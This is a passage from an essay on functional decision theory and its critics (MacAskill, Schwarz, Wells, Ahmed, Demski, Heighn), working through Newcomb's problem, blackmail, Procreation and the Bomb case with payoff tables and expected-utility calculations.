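MacAskill argues that the success of FDT's followers cannot show this without begging the question, because the theories calculate expected utility differently and each does best by its own calculation. Causal decision theorists say that two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, and evidential decision theorists can say the same of the act they recommend in the smoking lesion problem.

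One might reply that the money people take home is a neutral measure. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers play against a predictor who correctly predicts 99% of each group.

| | Box B was full | Box B was empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get \$1,000,000 | 10 people get \$0 | \$990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get \$1,001,000 | 990 people get \$1,000 | \$11,000 |

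Both sides accept these figures, which don't by themselves settle how to compare the two groups. The one-boxers are far ahead on average, but most of them found a full box and most of the two-boxers found an empty one. Among people who found the same thing in box B, the two-boxers are always \$1,000 ahead. Causal decision theorists think that only this second comparison is relevant to judging the act, while defenders of FDT reject it because it holds the prediction fixed.

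Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse their opponents of begging the question. They say that dismissing Newcomb's problem as a reward for irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the issue in dispute. MacAskill's point about expected utility resembles their complaint that "\$1,000 better either way" only restates the causal method.

A third option is to openly defend the premise that an act is rational if the best procedure selects it. Someone who does this would disagree with CDT about acts, and the success of FDT's followers would be relevant evidence. MacAskill's argument shows that she needs this premise, but it doesn't show that it is false.

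### The engineer's question

Wolfgang Schwarz had made a similar argument a year earlier in *On Functional Decision Theory*, without MacAskill's terminology. In one of his examples, a man can stop a blackmailer from ruining him by paying \$1 once, and is certain that he will never be in a similar position again. Schwarz thinks the man would be insane not to pay, but according to FDT he should refuse if the blackmailer is reliable enough at predicting refusals. Among people who have already received the demand, followers of CDT therefore do much better.

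Followers of FDT do better if one also counts how rarely blackmailers target them. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count this, at least when it results from the agent's own dispositions. But he thinks this amounts to asking which decision rule an engineer should choose to build an agent that gets the most utility over its lifetime. A good answer to that question needn't settle what the man should do once he has received the demand.

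The engineer might not choose FDT either, since some environments could punish its followers. She could also give her agent different goals. Schwarz imagines two clones under arrest who must each decide whether to confess. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. A follower of CDT who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own considers their combined sentence. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. She therefore has no reason to confess, and two such clones can each get one year. Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares about others. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations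 practically never arise in a world like ours.

A commenter named James objected that this abandons the distinction between goals and strategies, and with it any standard for evaluating decision theories. The objection is fair if the question is which theory best serves a given set of goals. But an engineer who only wants her agents to spend less time in prison has no reason to care whether she achieves this through their goals or their decision theory. Her success is therefore weak evidence about which decision theory is correct.

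Schwarz also argues that FDT doesn't quite answer the engineer's question. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist and be miserable. FDT therefore tells him to have children. An engineer designing only the son would have no reason to give him this rule, because the son's design can't affect what his father did. James replied that the story is inconsistent, since the father's own existence didn't depend on his choice in the same way. Schwarz answered that the man needs only some reason to believe his father faced the same choice.

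Some defenders of FDT accept the engineer's framing. A commenter on MacAskill's post proposed that the right act is the one that would be chosen by the agent CDT recommends building. Building a one-boxer before the prediction causes the predictor to fill the box, so on this view one-boxing is right even after the boxes are set. This is an indirect criterion for acts, and it answers MacAskill's question about what kind of theory FDT is. Schwarz would still want an argument for it, because he thinks how a person came to be in a situation is generally irrelevant to what she should do there.

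He suggests comparing theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about. By that test, he says, selfish followers of CDT generally do better than selfish followers of FDT. But he admits that he can't prove to a defender of FDT that his test is more adequate. Like the people he criticises, he prefers a measure that favours his own theory.

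### What did Yudkowsky and Soares mean?

Much of the paper suggests that FDT is a standard for acts. In the abstract, Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT's central idea a "normative principle for action", and in the conclusion they say FDT may be the correct normative theory of rational choice. They end their dilemmas by asking what the agent should do, and they call particular acts rational or correct. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a companion paper by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, introduces CDT and EDT as the leading "theories of rational action" and FDT as a theory that avoids the counterexamples to both.

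FDT's method also fits this reading, since an agent who follows it compares possible outputs of the decision function she already has. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant that compares whole decision functions and imitates the best one, and find no advantage in it. So an agent following FDT doesn't rank procedures and then follow the best one, though the indirect reading might suggest that she does.

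In arguing for FDT, however, they offer three reasons to take one box when both boxes are transparent. An agent with advance notice would commit herself to doing so, a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for having more information, and followers of FDT get more utility. They say that the argument from utility gives the other two their force. To illustrate it, they write that everyone can agree it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter adheres to FDT, because she would get more of what she wants out of life. They think it would be strange if a different theory of rationality were correct, so that parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children.

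The daughter example is about which theory it is good for someone to hold. A parent who follows CDT can also want their daughter to follow FDT, since this may cause future predictors to fill her boxes. The parent can still think that when she faces two full boxes, the rational act is to take both. Yudkowsky and Soares find this combination strange, but Parfit accepted a very similar view about Kate and the hitchhiker. The example shows how natural it is to connect good procedures with rational acts, but it doesn't show that the connection holds.

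They come closer to defending the connection when they discuss commitments. If it is rational to commit oneself to an act, they argue, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. They acknowledge that some causal decision theorists disagree, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, who accept that a rational agent may want to stop following CDT in future dilemmas. They reply that they prefer to "reserve the word 'rational' for decision procedures" that the best theory of normative action endorses. This supports the procedural reading, though it also implies that a theory about action comes first.

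*Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a later reply to a defender of FDT, makes the charge more bluntly. According to the post, FDT would be fine as a theory of what kind of agent to be, but its appeal comes entirely from confusing the procedure one wants to have with the one that is rational. This overstates the case, because Yudkowsky and Soares knew that many philosophers separate the two, and they rejected the separation. The better criticism is that they rely on a connection between procedures and acts without giving an argument that their opponents have to accept.

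### Objections that don't depend on the charge

MacAskill has other objections to FDT. One is the Bomb case, in which FDT recommends choosing a painful death. Two others concern subjunctive dependence. He argues that there is often no fact about which function a physical process computes, as in his example of a foreign calculator, and that small physical changes can abruptly change what FDT recommends.

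To show the jump in FDT's advice, MacAskill imagines a physical condition that makes people likely to one-box and also causes money to appear in their opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. He then imagines an agent who examines people for the condition and puts money in the box if she finds it. He expects FDT to recommend one-boxing in this case, because someone is now making a prediction. Many cases lie between these two, with agents who only partly understand what they are doing, and FDT's advice must change at some point. He finds it implausible that a tiny physical difference could matter so much.

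A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, doubted that the advice would change. He argued that the condition influences the decision and doesn't depend on it, whether or not another agent examines the condition. He added that sudden changes are normal whenever people choose the best option. If one hotel's price rises slowly, a traveller will at some point switch to another. This second reply explains why a gradual change in expected utility can produce a sudden change in advice, but not how to tell when a process has become enough like a predictor to count as one.

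The charge and these objections are independent, so either could succeed if the other failed. Even if everyone agreed that an act is rational when the best procedure selects it, defenders of FDT would still need to say which predictions depend on the agent's decision function. MacAskill allows that a lot of work might produce a version of FDT that avoids the problems with subjunctive dependence, but he sees little reason to attempt it. Demski points out that UDT already avoids these problems in simple one-player games with known chances, because one can rank policies there without deciding which physical processes compute the same function. A causal decision theorist can accept that ranking and still ask why the best policy should determine which act is rational.

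## By which measure do functional agents do better?

Policies are easy to rank when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts \$1 million in box B only if she predicts that the agent would leave the \$1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. The agent will see box B either full or empty and can take or leave the \$1,000 in each case, so the agent has four possible policies.

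| Policy | Chance that B is full | Winnings if B is full | Winnings if B is empty | Expected winnings beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take only B | 99% | \$1,000,000 | \$0 | \$990,000 |
| Take only B if it is full, both if it is empty | 99% | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000 | \$990,010 |
| Always take both | 1% | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 | \$11,000 |
| Take both if B is full, only B if it is empty | 1% | \$1,001,000 | \$0 | \$10,010 |

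FDT recommends taking only box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. This earns \$10 more on average than always taking one box, because the agent still gets \$1,000 when the predictor wrongly leaves box B empty. Always taking one box earns \$979,000 more on average than always taking both, and it remains the better of the two as long as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

A causal decision theorist can cite the same table. The agent can see whether box B is full before she chooses, and taking both boxes pays \$1,000 more either way.

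Both sides calculate correctly. One-boxing has higher expected winnings because the calculation weights each payoff by the chance of seeing a full box, which depends on what the agent would do if she saw one. The causal decision theorist ignores this chance because the agent has already seen whether the box is full.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers over their smaller winnings by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Yudkowsky has a one-boxer ask this in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, and the two-boxer replies that it isn't his fault if the predictor rewards only people with irrational dispositions.

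Allan Gibbard and William Harper had given this reply in 1978. If someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, they wrote, then irrationality will be richly rewarded. Lewis defended the reply for the opaque version of the problem in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argued that two-boxers never had a choice about having a million, because there was no million there when they chose. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since one-boxing doesn't cause the predictor to fill the box.

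Lewis then asked whether one-boxers also have to accept this moral. He took them to be followers of EDT, and imagined a predictor who leaves a million only for people who will make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. Let $M$ be the proposition that she has left the million, $A_1$ that the agent takes one box, and $A_2$ that the agent takes both. $C$ stands for the agent's degrees of belief. One-boxing is irrational by EDT's standard when

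$$C(M \mid A_1) < C(M \mid A_2) + 0.001$$

where 0.001 is the \$1,000 as a fraction of the million. But if one-boxing is the irrational choice, an agent who trusts the predictor will be nearly certain of finding the million if she takes one box, and of not finding it if she takes both. The inequality is then false, and one-boxing is rational after all. Supposing that two-boxing is the irrational choice leads to a similar contradiction. If the two choices were tied, the predictor would never leave a million, and two-boxing would be better by \$1,000, so they wouldn't be tied.

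So such a predictor is impossible, and followers of EDT never have to say that they expected the irrational choice to bring riches. Lewis reluctantly called the result a standoff in which both sides can be consistent, whether they think the one-boxers' wealth proves a great deal or nothing.

Lewis's argument also applies to FDT as long as the prediction depends on the agent's decision function. If the predictor promised a million for whatever output FDT advises against, that output would become the best one, and FDT would recommend it. This explains why FDT looks so good in problems about predictors, but it doesn't show that wealth is evidence of rationality.

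### Did both kinds of agent have the same opportunities?

Ian Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, credits Gibbard and Harper with the two-boxers' reply and lists Lewis and James Joyce (1999) among those who endorse it. He develops it with a case called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts a million dollars in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes and takes one box every month, so she nearly always gets a million. Green has green eyes and takes both, so she nearly always gets \$1,000. Blue is far richer, but she could have had another \$1,000 each month by taking both boxes, whereas Green could not have done better.

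Wells thinks that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem likewise owe their wealth to their opportunities, in spite of their choices. Suppose the predictor scans people's brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with the property regularly get a chance to win a million, and people without it rarely do.

Followers of FDT would also take both boxes in Bluecomb. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein recommend two-boxing when the predictor goes only by eye colour, because eye colour doesn't depend on the agent's decision function. They would reject the comparison with a brain scan if what the scan detects does depend on that function. Wells, writing about EDT and CDT, doesn't consider this kind of dependence. A defender of FDT will say that Wells has counted as luck something the agent settles by choosing.

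Wells also considers someone who looks inside the box before choosing and then takes only that box, whatever she sees. He calls this insane, and again attributes her wealth to her opportunities. But FDT also recommends taking only that box if it is full.

Wells wanted a fair test in which everyone has the same chance of finding money. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a \$6,000 cheque or a \$4,000 invoice. The agent may take the box for free or pay \$3,000 for it, which gets her nothing extra. A predictor has forecast whether she will pay. It turns on a light if the box contains the cheque and it predicted that she would take the box for free. It leaves the light off if the box contains the invoice and it predicted that she would pay. Otherwise it tosses another coin to decide whether to turn on the light. The agent can look at the light before choosing,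 or pay \$2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is never wrong and the light is on. If the agent pays for the box, it must contain the cheque, so she is sure to gain \$3,000. If she takes it for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the invoice, and her expected gain is about \$2,667. EDT therefore recommends paying. It also recommends paying if the light is off, because she then expects to lose about \$3,667 by paying and is certain to lose \$4,000 by taking the box for free. A follower of EDT who foresees this pays \$2,000 not to look, then takes the box for free, and loses \$1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free either way, and gains \$1,000 on average.

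Wells concludes that EDT is false. His argument doesn't count against FDT, which agrees with CDT here. The agent's decision function may affect the light, but it can't affect the coin that determined what is in the box, so paying \$3,000 only loses money.

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He argues that Wells's story could describe four different decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He also offers a case in which both groups have the same opportunities but followers of CDT end up worse off.

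In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed also attacks what he calls the "opportunity defence", the claim that two-boxers who left with \$1,000 never had an opportunity to get more. He draws on Frankfurt cases from the debate about free will. In a typical case, someone performs an act of his own accord, but a bystander would have made him perform it if he had been about to do anything else. Advocates of these cases usually claim that he had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this claim about a Frankfurt case cannot use the opportunity defence. Causal decision theorists who reject the claim can still use it.

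In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a 2021 post about Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz explains why the argument over opportunities is hard to settle. Suppose he hosts a dinner at which supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu and supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The supporters of CDT eat better, but this is no evidence for their theory, because the two groups didn't face the same choice. Comparing how well people do is relevant only if they faced the same choice, and the two theories suggest different accounts of when that is so.

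| Two agents face the same choice if they share | Who does better with an opaque box? | Who does better with transparent boxes? |
|---|---|---|
| the general description of the problem, whatever they see (FDT) | one-boxers | one-boxers |
| the same information when they choose (Ahmed) | one-boxers | two-boxers |
| all relevant facts outside their control (Schwarz) | two-boxers | two-boxers |

Schwarz admits he can't justify his own account without begging the question, and he thinks Ahmed and the defenders of FDT can't justify theirs either. He seems right about statistics taken alone. Anyone who uses them as evidence for FDT first has to explain why people who see a full box and people who see an empty one belong in the same comparison.

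### Blackmail

In the blackmail example from *On Functional Decision Theory*, exposing Donald's indiscretion would also reveal Stormy as a blackmailer, so she will probably leave him alone if she can tell that he would refuse to pay.

How much this protects him depends on how accurate she is. Let $d$ be the sum she demands and $R$ what exposure would cost him. Let $h$ be the chance that she blackmails someone who would pay, and $f$ the chance that she blackmails someone who would refuse. People who would pay lose $hd$ on average, and people who would refuse lose $fR$. Refusing is the better policy if

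$$\frac{f}{h} < \frac{d}{R}$$

Suppose exposure would cost \$100,000. If Stormy demands \$99,000, refusing is the better policy as long as she blackmails refusers less than 99% as often as payers. If she demands only \$1, refusing is better only if she blackmails refusers less than 1/100,000 as often as payers.

James, the commenter who objected to Schwarz's remarks about goals, similarly noted that FDT recommends paying a small enough demand if a blackmailer sometimes picks victims regardless of how they would respond. Schwarz agreed, but said a blackmailer could still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing to pay \$1. Anyone who refused her would then lose \$99,999 more than someone who paid.

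Schwarz accepts that followers of FDT can do better on average if we also count the people who are never blackmailed, but he denies that this comparison shows which choice is right. He adds that the comparison doesn't favour FDT in particular, because a follower of CDT who is proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to paying would also rarely be blackmailed.

A LessWrong user called dxu defended FDT against Schwarz's objection that someone who has received a blackmail demand no longer has the option of not being blackmailed. According to dxu, the objection assumes that the person deliberating is the real Donald and not a hypothetical one whose response Stormy is considering. If he would refuse, dxu argued, he is probably hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he is sure he himself is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He thought he understood dxu's point but found no argument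 that it was relevant to rational choice.

### Procreation

In Schwarz's example Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children. Followers of FDT do worse in this case even if one counts how they came to face their choice. A man who follows FDT, as his father probably did, has children and is miserable, while a follower of CDT with such a father stays childless and has a much better life. Schwarz could see no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here.

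One commenter on his post objected that comparing the two sons' lives is unfair to FDT because the sons don't face the same problem. The son who follows CDT can have a good life by staying childless, whereas the son who follows FDT would probably never have existed if he stayed childless, because his father's decision depends on the same function as his own.

Heighn, a defender of FDT, gave the same answer to a critic, who reported the exchange in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. The critic had said that followers of FDT could do better by following CDT. Heighn replied that following CDT wasn't one of the options, since the man could choose only whether to have children. The critic answered that people who take his advice still have better lives.

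Heighn's reply closely resembles Lewis's point about the million. The man who follows FDT never had the option of a childless life, given the father he actually had, just as two-boxers, according to Lewis, never had the option of taking a million. If the reply explains away the misery of FDT's followers, a causal decision theorist can ask why it doesn't also explain away the poverty of two-boxers. Heighn could answer that the father's choice depends on the man's decision function, and that his own argument counts such dependence in both cases. But then the argument relies on FDT's view of what depends on what, which the critic rejects.

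The comparison would be symmetrical if each man's father followed the same theory as he does. Followers of FDT would then exist and be miserable, while most followers of CDT would never be born. FDT does better in this version if, as Schwarz stipulates, a miserable life is better than none. Among the men who exist, followers of CDT still have better lives.

### Fair problems

Any decision theory does badly if someone punishes its followers. MacAskill imagines a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, and where he would want his child to adopt any other theory. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by limiting their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does or would do in that dilemma.

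Schwarz asked what kind of dependence they mean. He argued that if they mean evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that even the standard Newcomb problem isn't fair, since what the agent gets also depends on the contents of a box that she can't control. Schwarz could vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thought this reading was tailored to FDT.

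A defender could define the condition more precisely: a problem is fair if everyone with the same policy has the same expected payoff. This excludes problems that punish people for the theory they hold, but allows those that reward predicted one-boxing. But then no theory can do better in a fair problem than one that always picks the policy with the highest expected payoff. That theory's success follows from the definition of fairness, and critics can still ask why such problems are the right test of an act.

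Schwarz and another commenter worked out an example that would count as fair by this definition. On Monday Alice pays Fred \$20, and on Friday she asks him to give back \$9. She convinces him that before paying him she had worked out what FDT would recommend. It recommended returning the money, and this amused her so much that she paid him \$20. If it had recommended keeping the money, she would have paid only \$10. A follower of FDT returns the \$9, because he compares the \$11 he would have if FDT recommends returning it with the \$10 he would have if FDT recommends keeping it. But Fred already has the \$20, and Alice can't take any of it from him. Her payment doesn't depend on which theory he follows, so a follower of CDT also gets \$20 and keeps it all. The commenter chose small sums because he suspected that a million dollars makes one-boxing look more attractive than it should. As with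 the transparent boxes, FDT recommends giving up money that is already there, and many people who would leave \$1,000 behind to become millionaires may hesitate to give Alice \$9.

### Prior expected utility

In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski ranks policies by their expected utility according to the probabilities that define the problem, which he calls the prior. This measure doesn't require a definition of fairness. UDT is optimal by this measure because it selects the policy that does best according to its own prior. Demski restricts this claim to single-player games in extensive form, but he thinks it covers much of what MacAskill discusses.

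A game in extensive form is a tree. At each branching point, either a player makes a decision or a chance event occurs with a known probability, and every path through the tree ends in a payoff. If a player can't tell some of her decision points apart, they form an *information set*, and she has to choose the same act at all of them. A strategy assigns an act to each of her information sets, which makes it a policy in UDT's sense. In a single-player game, the optimal strategy is the one with the highest expected payoff at the start.

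For problems in which the agent makes one observation and then acts, the prior expected utility of a policy $\pi$ is

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{x} P_\pi(x)\cdot U(x, \pi(x))$$

Here $x$ is a possible observation, $\pi(x)$ is the act the policy assigns to it, and $U(x,\pi(x))$ is the expected payoff of that act after that observation. $P_\pi(x)$ is the probability that someone with this policy will observe $x$. This formula gives the expected winnings for the transparent boxes.

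MacAskill doubted that this was a good measure, or that FDT does well by it. He imagined choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich when he had expected to prefer avocado but, after tasting both, has evidence that he prefers hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility under his prior, and he thought FDT would recommend it, but he should obviously choose hummus.

Demski replied that the prior ranks policies, and that a policy can respond to what the agent learns. Suppose that MacAskill was 70% sure he would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich he prefers is worth 10 to him and the other is worth 4. Three of his policies are then worth

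$$\text{always avocado: } \ 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 4 = 8.2$$

$$\text{always hummus: } \ 0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 4 = 5.8$$

$$\text{whichever he turns out to prefer: } \ 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 10 = 10$$

According to the prior itself, he should choose hummus if he discovers he prefers it. Demski's reply fully answers the example, because MacAskill treated the prior as a ranking of sandwiches, when Demski meant it to rank ways of responding to evidence.

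Demski's measure is easy to apply to the sandwich case because what MacAskill would choose has no effect on which sandwich he prefers. $P_\pi(x)$ is the same for every policy, so the best policy picks the best act after each observation. Game theorists would say that the optimal strategy is also *subgame-optimal*, meaning that it remains the best way to continue from the start of any self-contained later part of the game. With transparent boxes, the probability of seeing a full box B is 99% or 1%, depending on what the agent would do if she saw it. The best policy can include an act that costs her \$1,000 when she performs it, because the policy makes her much more likely to see a full box.

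Chance events in a standard game tree have the same probabilities whatever the player's strategy, so a tree for this problem has to represent the prediction in some other way. One can suppose that the predictor shows two full boxes to a simulation of the agent, who can't tell whether she is the simulation. The simulated and real decisions then belong to the same information set, and the optimal strategy is to take one box in both. Two-boxing is better by \$1,000 if one considers only the real decision. But a subgame can't contain just part of an information set, so the real decision alone isn't a subgame, and one-boxing doesn't violate subgame optimality in the strict sense.

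Schwarz would presumably reject this tree, since he is sure that he is real. If the agent can tell the two decisions apart, her best strategy is to take one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality, but the simulation would then be useless for predicting her. A causal decision theorist can avoid this problem by supposing that the predictor uses another method, such as studying the agent's past choices. The agent can then be certain that she is making the real decision, though the probability of seeing a full box still depends on her policy.

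Demski's measure also requires a prior, which descriptions of decision problems don't always supply. He proposes that anyone who states a problem should have in mind a well-specified way of putting agents into it, and that this "construction" provides the probabilities. In Blackmail, for example, one would have to specify how often Stormy targets people who would refuse. Schwarz generally considers such facts irrelevant to what Donald should do once he receives the demand. Demski also concedes that his measure doesn't settle games with several players, or cases where the agent is uncertain about logical facts. It can handle Stormy if her behaviour follows fixed probabilities, but not if she is a second player choosing her own strategy.

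Even with a clear construction, the ranking depends on whose information one uses. MacAskill imagines that long-dead predictors have filled the boxes his daughter will face. If he didn't know what was in them, he would hope she follows EDT or FDT. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope she follows CDT, because she would get \$1,000 more. Demski's measure uses the probabilities that define the problem, so it ignores what the father has learned. That is reasonable for comparing policies in advance, but a father who knows what is in the boxes also has good reason to want her to take both.

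Followers of CDT can accept Demski's ranking of policies. Before the predictor has examined her, a follower of CDT who would otherwise always take both boxes should pay up to \$979,010 for a device that will make her leave the \$1,000 behind if she sees two full boxes. Once she sees them, she would pay up to \$1,000 to switch the device off. A defender of FDT will point out that if the predictor could foresee this, box B would probably have been empty and the device would have been worth very little. The follower of CDT can agree, and conclude that she should have bought a device with no off switch. Prior expected utility explains why a device with no off switch is worth more, but not why it would be irrational to switch off the device she has.

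## What does the Bomb case show?

An agent who faces two full boxes and leaves the one with \$1,000 behind still gets a million dollars. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case called Bomb, in which an agent who follows FDT gets nothing for her sacrifice and dies painfully.

The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and she will certainly burn slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but she has to pay \$100 to take it. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her to predict her choice. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and put nothing there if it took Left. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note explaining that it had predicted she would take Right and so had put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe.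 She has a happy life, and she knows that she will never meet anyone else or make another choice that someone has predicted.

CDT and EDT both recommend taking Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, even though the agent knows it will kill her. If her decision function's output were "Left", the simulation's output would have been "Left" too. The predictor would then have put no bomb in Left, and she could have taken it for free.

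### The policy and the act

Let $L$ be the sum of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death. If the agent's policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb there, she will see one only if the predictor makes a mistake. If her policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb, she will almost certainly see one and have to pay. Before the predictor acts, her expected losses are

$$\text{Left: } \ 10^{-24} \times L$$

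$$\text{Right: } \ (1-10^{-24}) \times 100 \;\approx\; 100$$

The policy of taking Left is better if $L$ is less than about \$10<sup>26</sup>, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Heighn gives the same figure in *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1 Why FDT Isn't Crazy* and concludes that Left is the correct choice for anyone who values her life at less than that. People routinely accept much greater risks of death to save less than \$100, for instance by driving to a cheaper shop.

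Once the agent has seen the bomb, taking Left means burning to death, a loss of $L$, and taking Right costs her \$100. Right is then better if she would rather lose \$100 than burn to death.

MacAskill objects that FDT violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the principle that an agent who is certain of the state of the world, and of how much utility each act would give her in that state, should choose the act that gives her the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory has to satisfy it, because someone who knows what each act will lead to has no need to calculate expected utilities.

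One might object that nobody should be completely certain what is in a box. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that he could state a similar principle for near-certainty. If burning to death is as bad as losing \$10 million, the agent should take Right unless she is more than 99.999% sure, after looking, that Left is harmless.

### What the disposition brings her

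In other cases where FDT recommends an act that leaves the agent worse off, she has usually already gained something from being disposed to perform it. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because she was disposed to pay, and the agent who ignores threats had a period of freedom before the fatal threat. But the agent in Bomb has gained nothing from her willingness to take Left. The predictor should have foreseen her choice and left that box empty, but it made a mistake.

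Taking Left can't benefit her later, either. The predictor is dead, there is nobody left to impress or deter, and no one will predict her choices again. The only remaining reason to take Left is that, before the predictor acted, someone with her policy was almost certain to find the box empty. Even Gauthier's later theory, which supports paying the driver, implies that she should take Right, because carrying out her plan leaves her worse off than if she had never had it.

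*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, repeats the objection and adds another case. Everyone is in a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes the agent only if it predicts that she will painfully cut off her own leg thirty years later. The predictor is right 99.9% of the time, and cutting off the leg does no good in itself. FDT implies she should cut it off. This case isolates the act less completely than Bomb, because the agent has had thirty years of life that she would probably have missed if she were unwilling to lose the leg.

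Defenders of FDT have complained to the blogger that it is unfair to say these sacrifices bring no benefit, since agents disposed to make them do better on the whole. The blogger replies in the post that the agent already knows what will happen if she acts, and that none of it is good for her. In Bomb, she gains nothing even if we count benefits she has already received.

### The gambler who lost

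Demski doesn't find FDT's advice in Bomb bizarre. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who has lost a bet he had only a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing. The gambler now knows that he lost, but that doesn't show he was wrong to bet. Vaniver, the commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who gave the example of the two hotels, similarly argues that it would be silly to call people morons for boarding a plane that crashed, because they had no way of knowing it would crash.

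These comparisons support the policy of taking Left but not the act, because the gambler and the passengers chose before they knew the result, while the agent in Bomb chooses after learning it. If a passenger learned that her plane was going to crash and could still get off, she would be foolish to stay on board on the grounds that flying is usually safe.

Vaniver also has an example in which the agent does choose afterwards. A good predictor offers her a bet on a fair coin. She wins \$2 if she calls it correctly and owes \$1 if she doesn't, but the predictor pays only people who would themselves pay after losing. The bet is worth

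$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 = 0.50$$

dollars to someone who would pay, and nothing to someone who would not. If she has just lost, Guaranteed Payoffs implies that she should keep her dollar. Many people will think that she should pay, which counts against the principle. But they may think so because people ought to honour their bets. The agent in Bomb doesn't owe anyone anything.

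Heighn's defence is also mainly about the policy. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* emphasises that people who would take Left almost never see a bomb and so keep their lives for free. In *All of Heighn's Comments + Replies*, Heighn explains that the question is which decision theory to adopt now, knowing that one might face Bomb later, and grants that for someone who is already facing the bomb, "all that matters is the bomb". This concedes the critics' point about the act. Another commenter objected that the statement is false for a follower of UDT, who still cares about the situations without a bomb even while looking at one. That objection does defend the act, but only by assuming that those situations are still relevant to it.

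Heighn also suggests that if the agent sees a bomb, her decision procedure has already chosen Right in the predictor's simulation, so she will necessarily choose Right again. This would be correct if the predictor were perfect, and nobody who would take Left could then be in the situation. But MacAskill's predictor can make mistakes, so the agent can take Left. The bomb is overwhelming evidence that she will choose Right, but it doesn't settle whether she should.

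### How did she get there?

Demski thinks Bomb seems to count against FDT only because MacAskill describes it from the point of view of someone who has already seen the bomb. The predictor's known error rate implies that things could have gone differently, and Demski insists on taking those other possibilities into account. He therefore applies his requirement that every problem come with a construction, meaning an account of how agents get into the situation, and judges a decision theory by how well its followers deal with that whole process.

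Suppose a trillion trillion people enter the Bomb case before the predictor simulates them. If all of them would take Left, about one would die and the rest would pay nothing. If all of them would take Right, nearly all would lose \$100.

Demski also points out that this comparison doesn't depend on the logically impossible scenarios that make FDT controversial. Leonard Savage's standard framework represents a decision as a table of acts, possible states of the world, and outcomes. A table for Bomb can include only the certain choice between burning and paying \$100, but this leaves out the predictor. If the table includes the predictor's chances of error, Demski says, the framework favours Left. He is right that this second table needs no unusual mathematics. But the two sides disagree about which table an agent should use once she has seen the bomb, and Savage's framework doesn't settle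 this.

Requiring a construction is reasonable, since it stops people from inventing situations that could never arise. It also shows how much FDT's advice depends on history. Suppose that someone repeats the predictor's procedure until it produces a bomb, and only then lets the agent choose. Every agent now ends up facing a bomb, whatever her policy. Those who would take Left die, and those who would take Right lose \$100, so the best policy is to take Right. If the agent knows that this is how she got there, FDT recommends Right, although the boxes in front of her are the same as before.

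Demski accepts this kind of dependence. He notes that if a problem specified only that Left is certainly terrible and Right much less so, followers of CDT and EDT would consider it the same problem as Bomb, while followers of FDT would consider it radically different. For a causal decision theorist, the bomb's history matters only if it is evidence about what will happen next. We can work out the best policy from how the problem is constructed, but we need a further argument to show that someone who can see the bomb should still follow that policy.

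### What does the simulation see?

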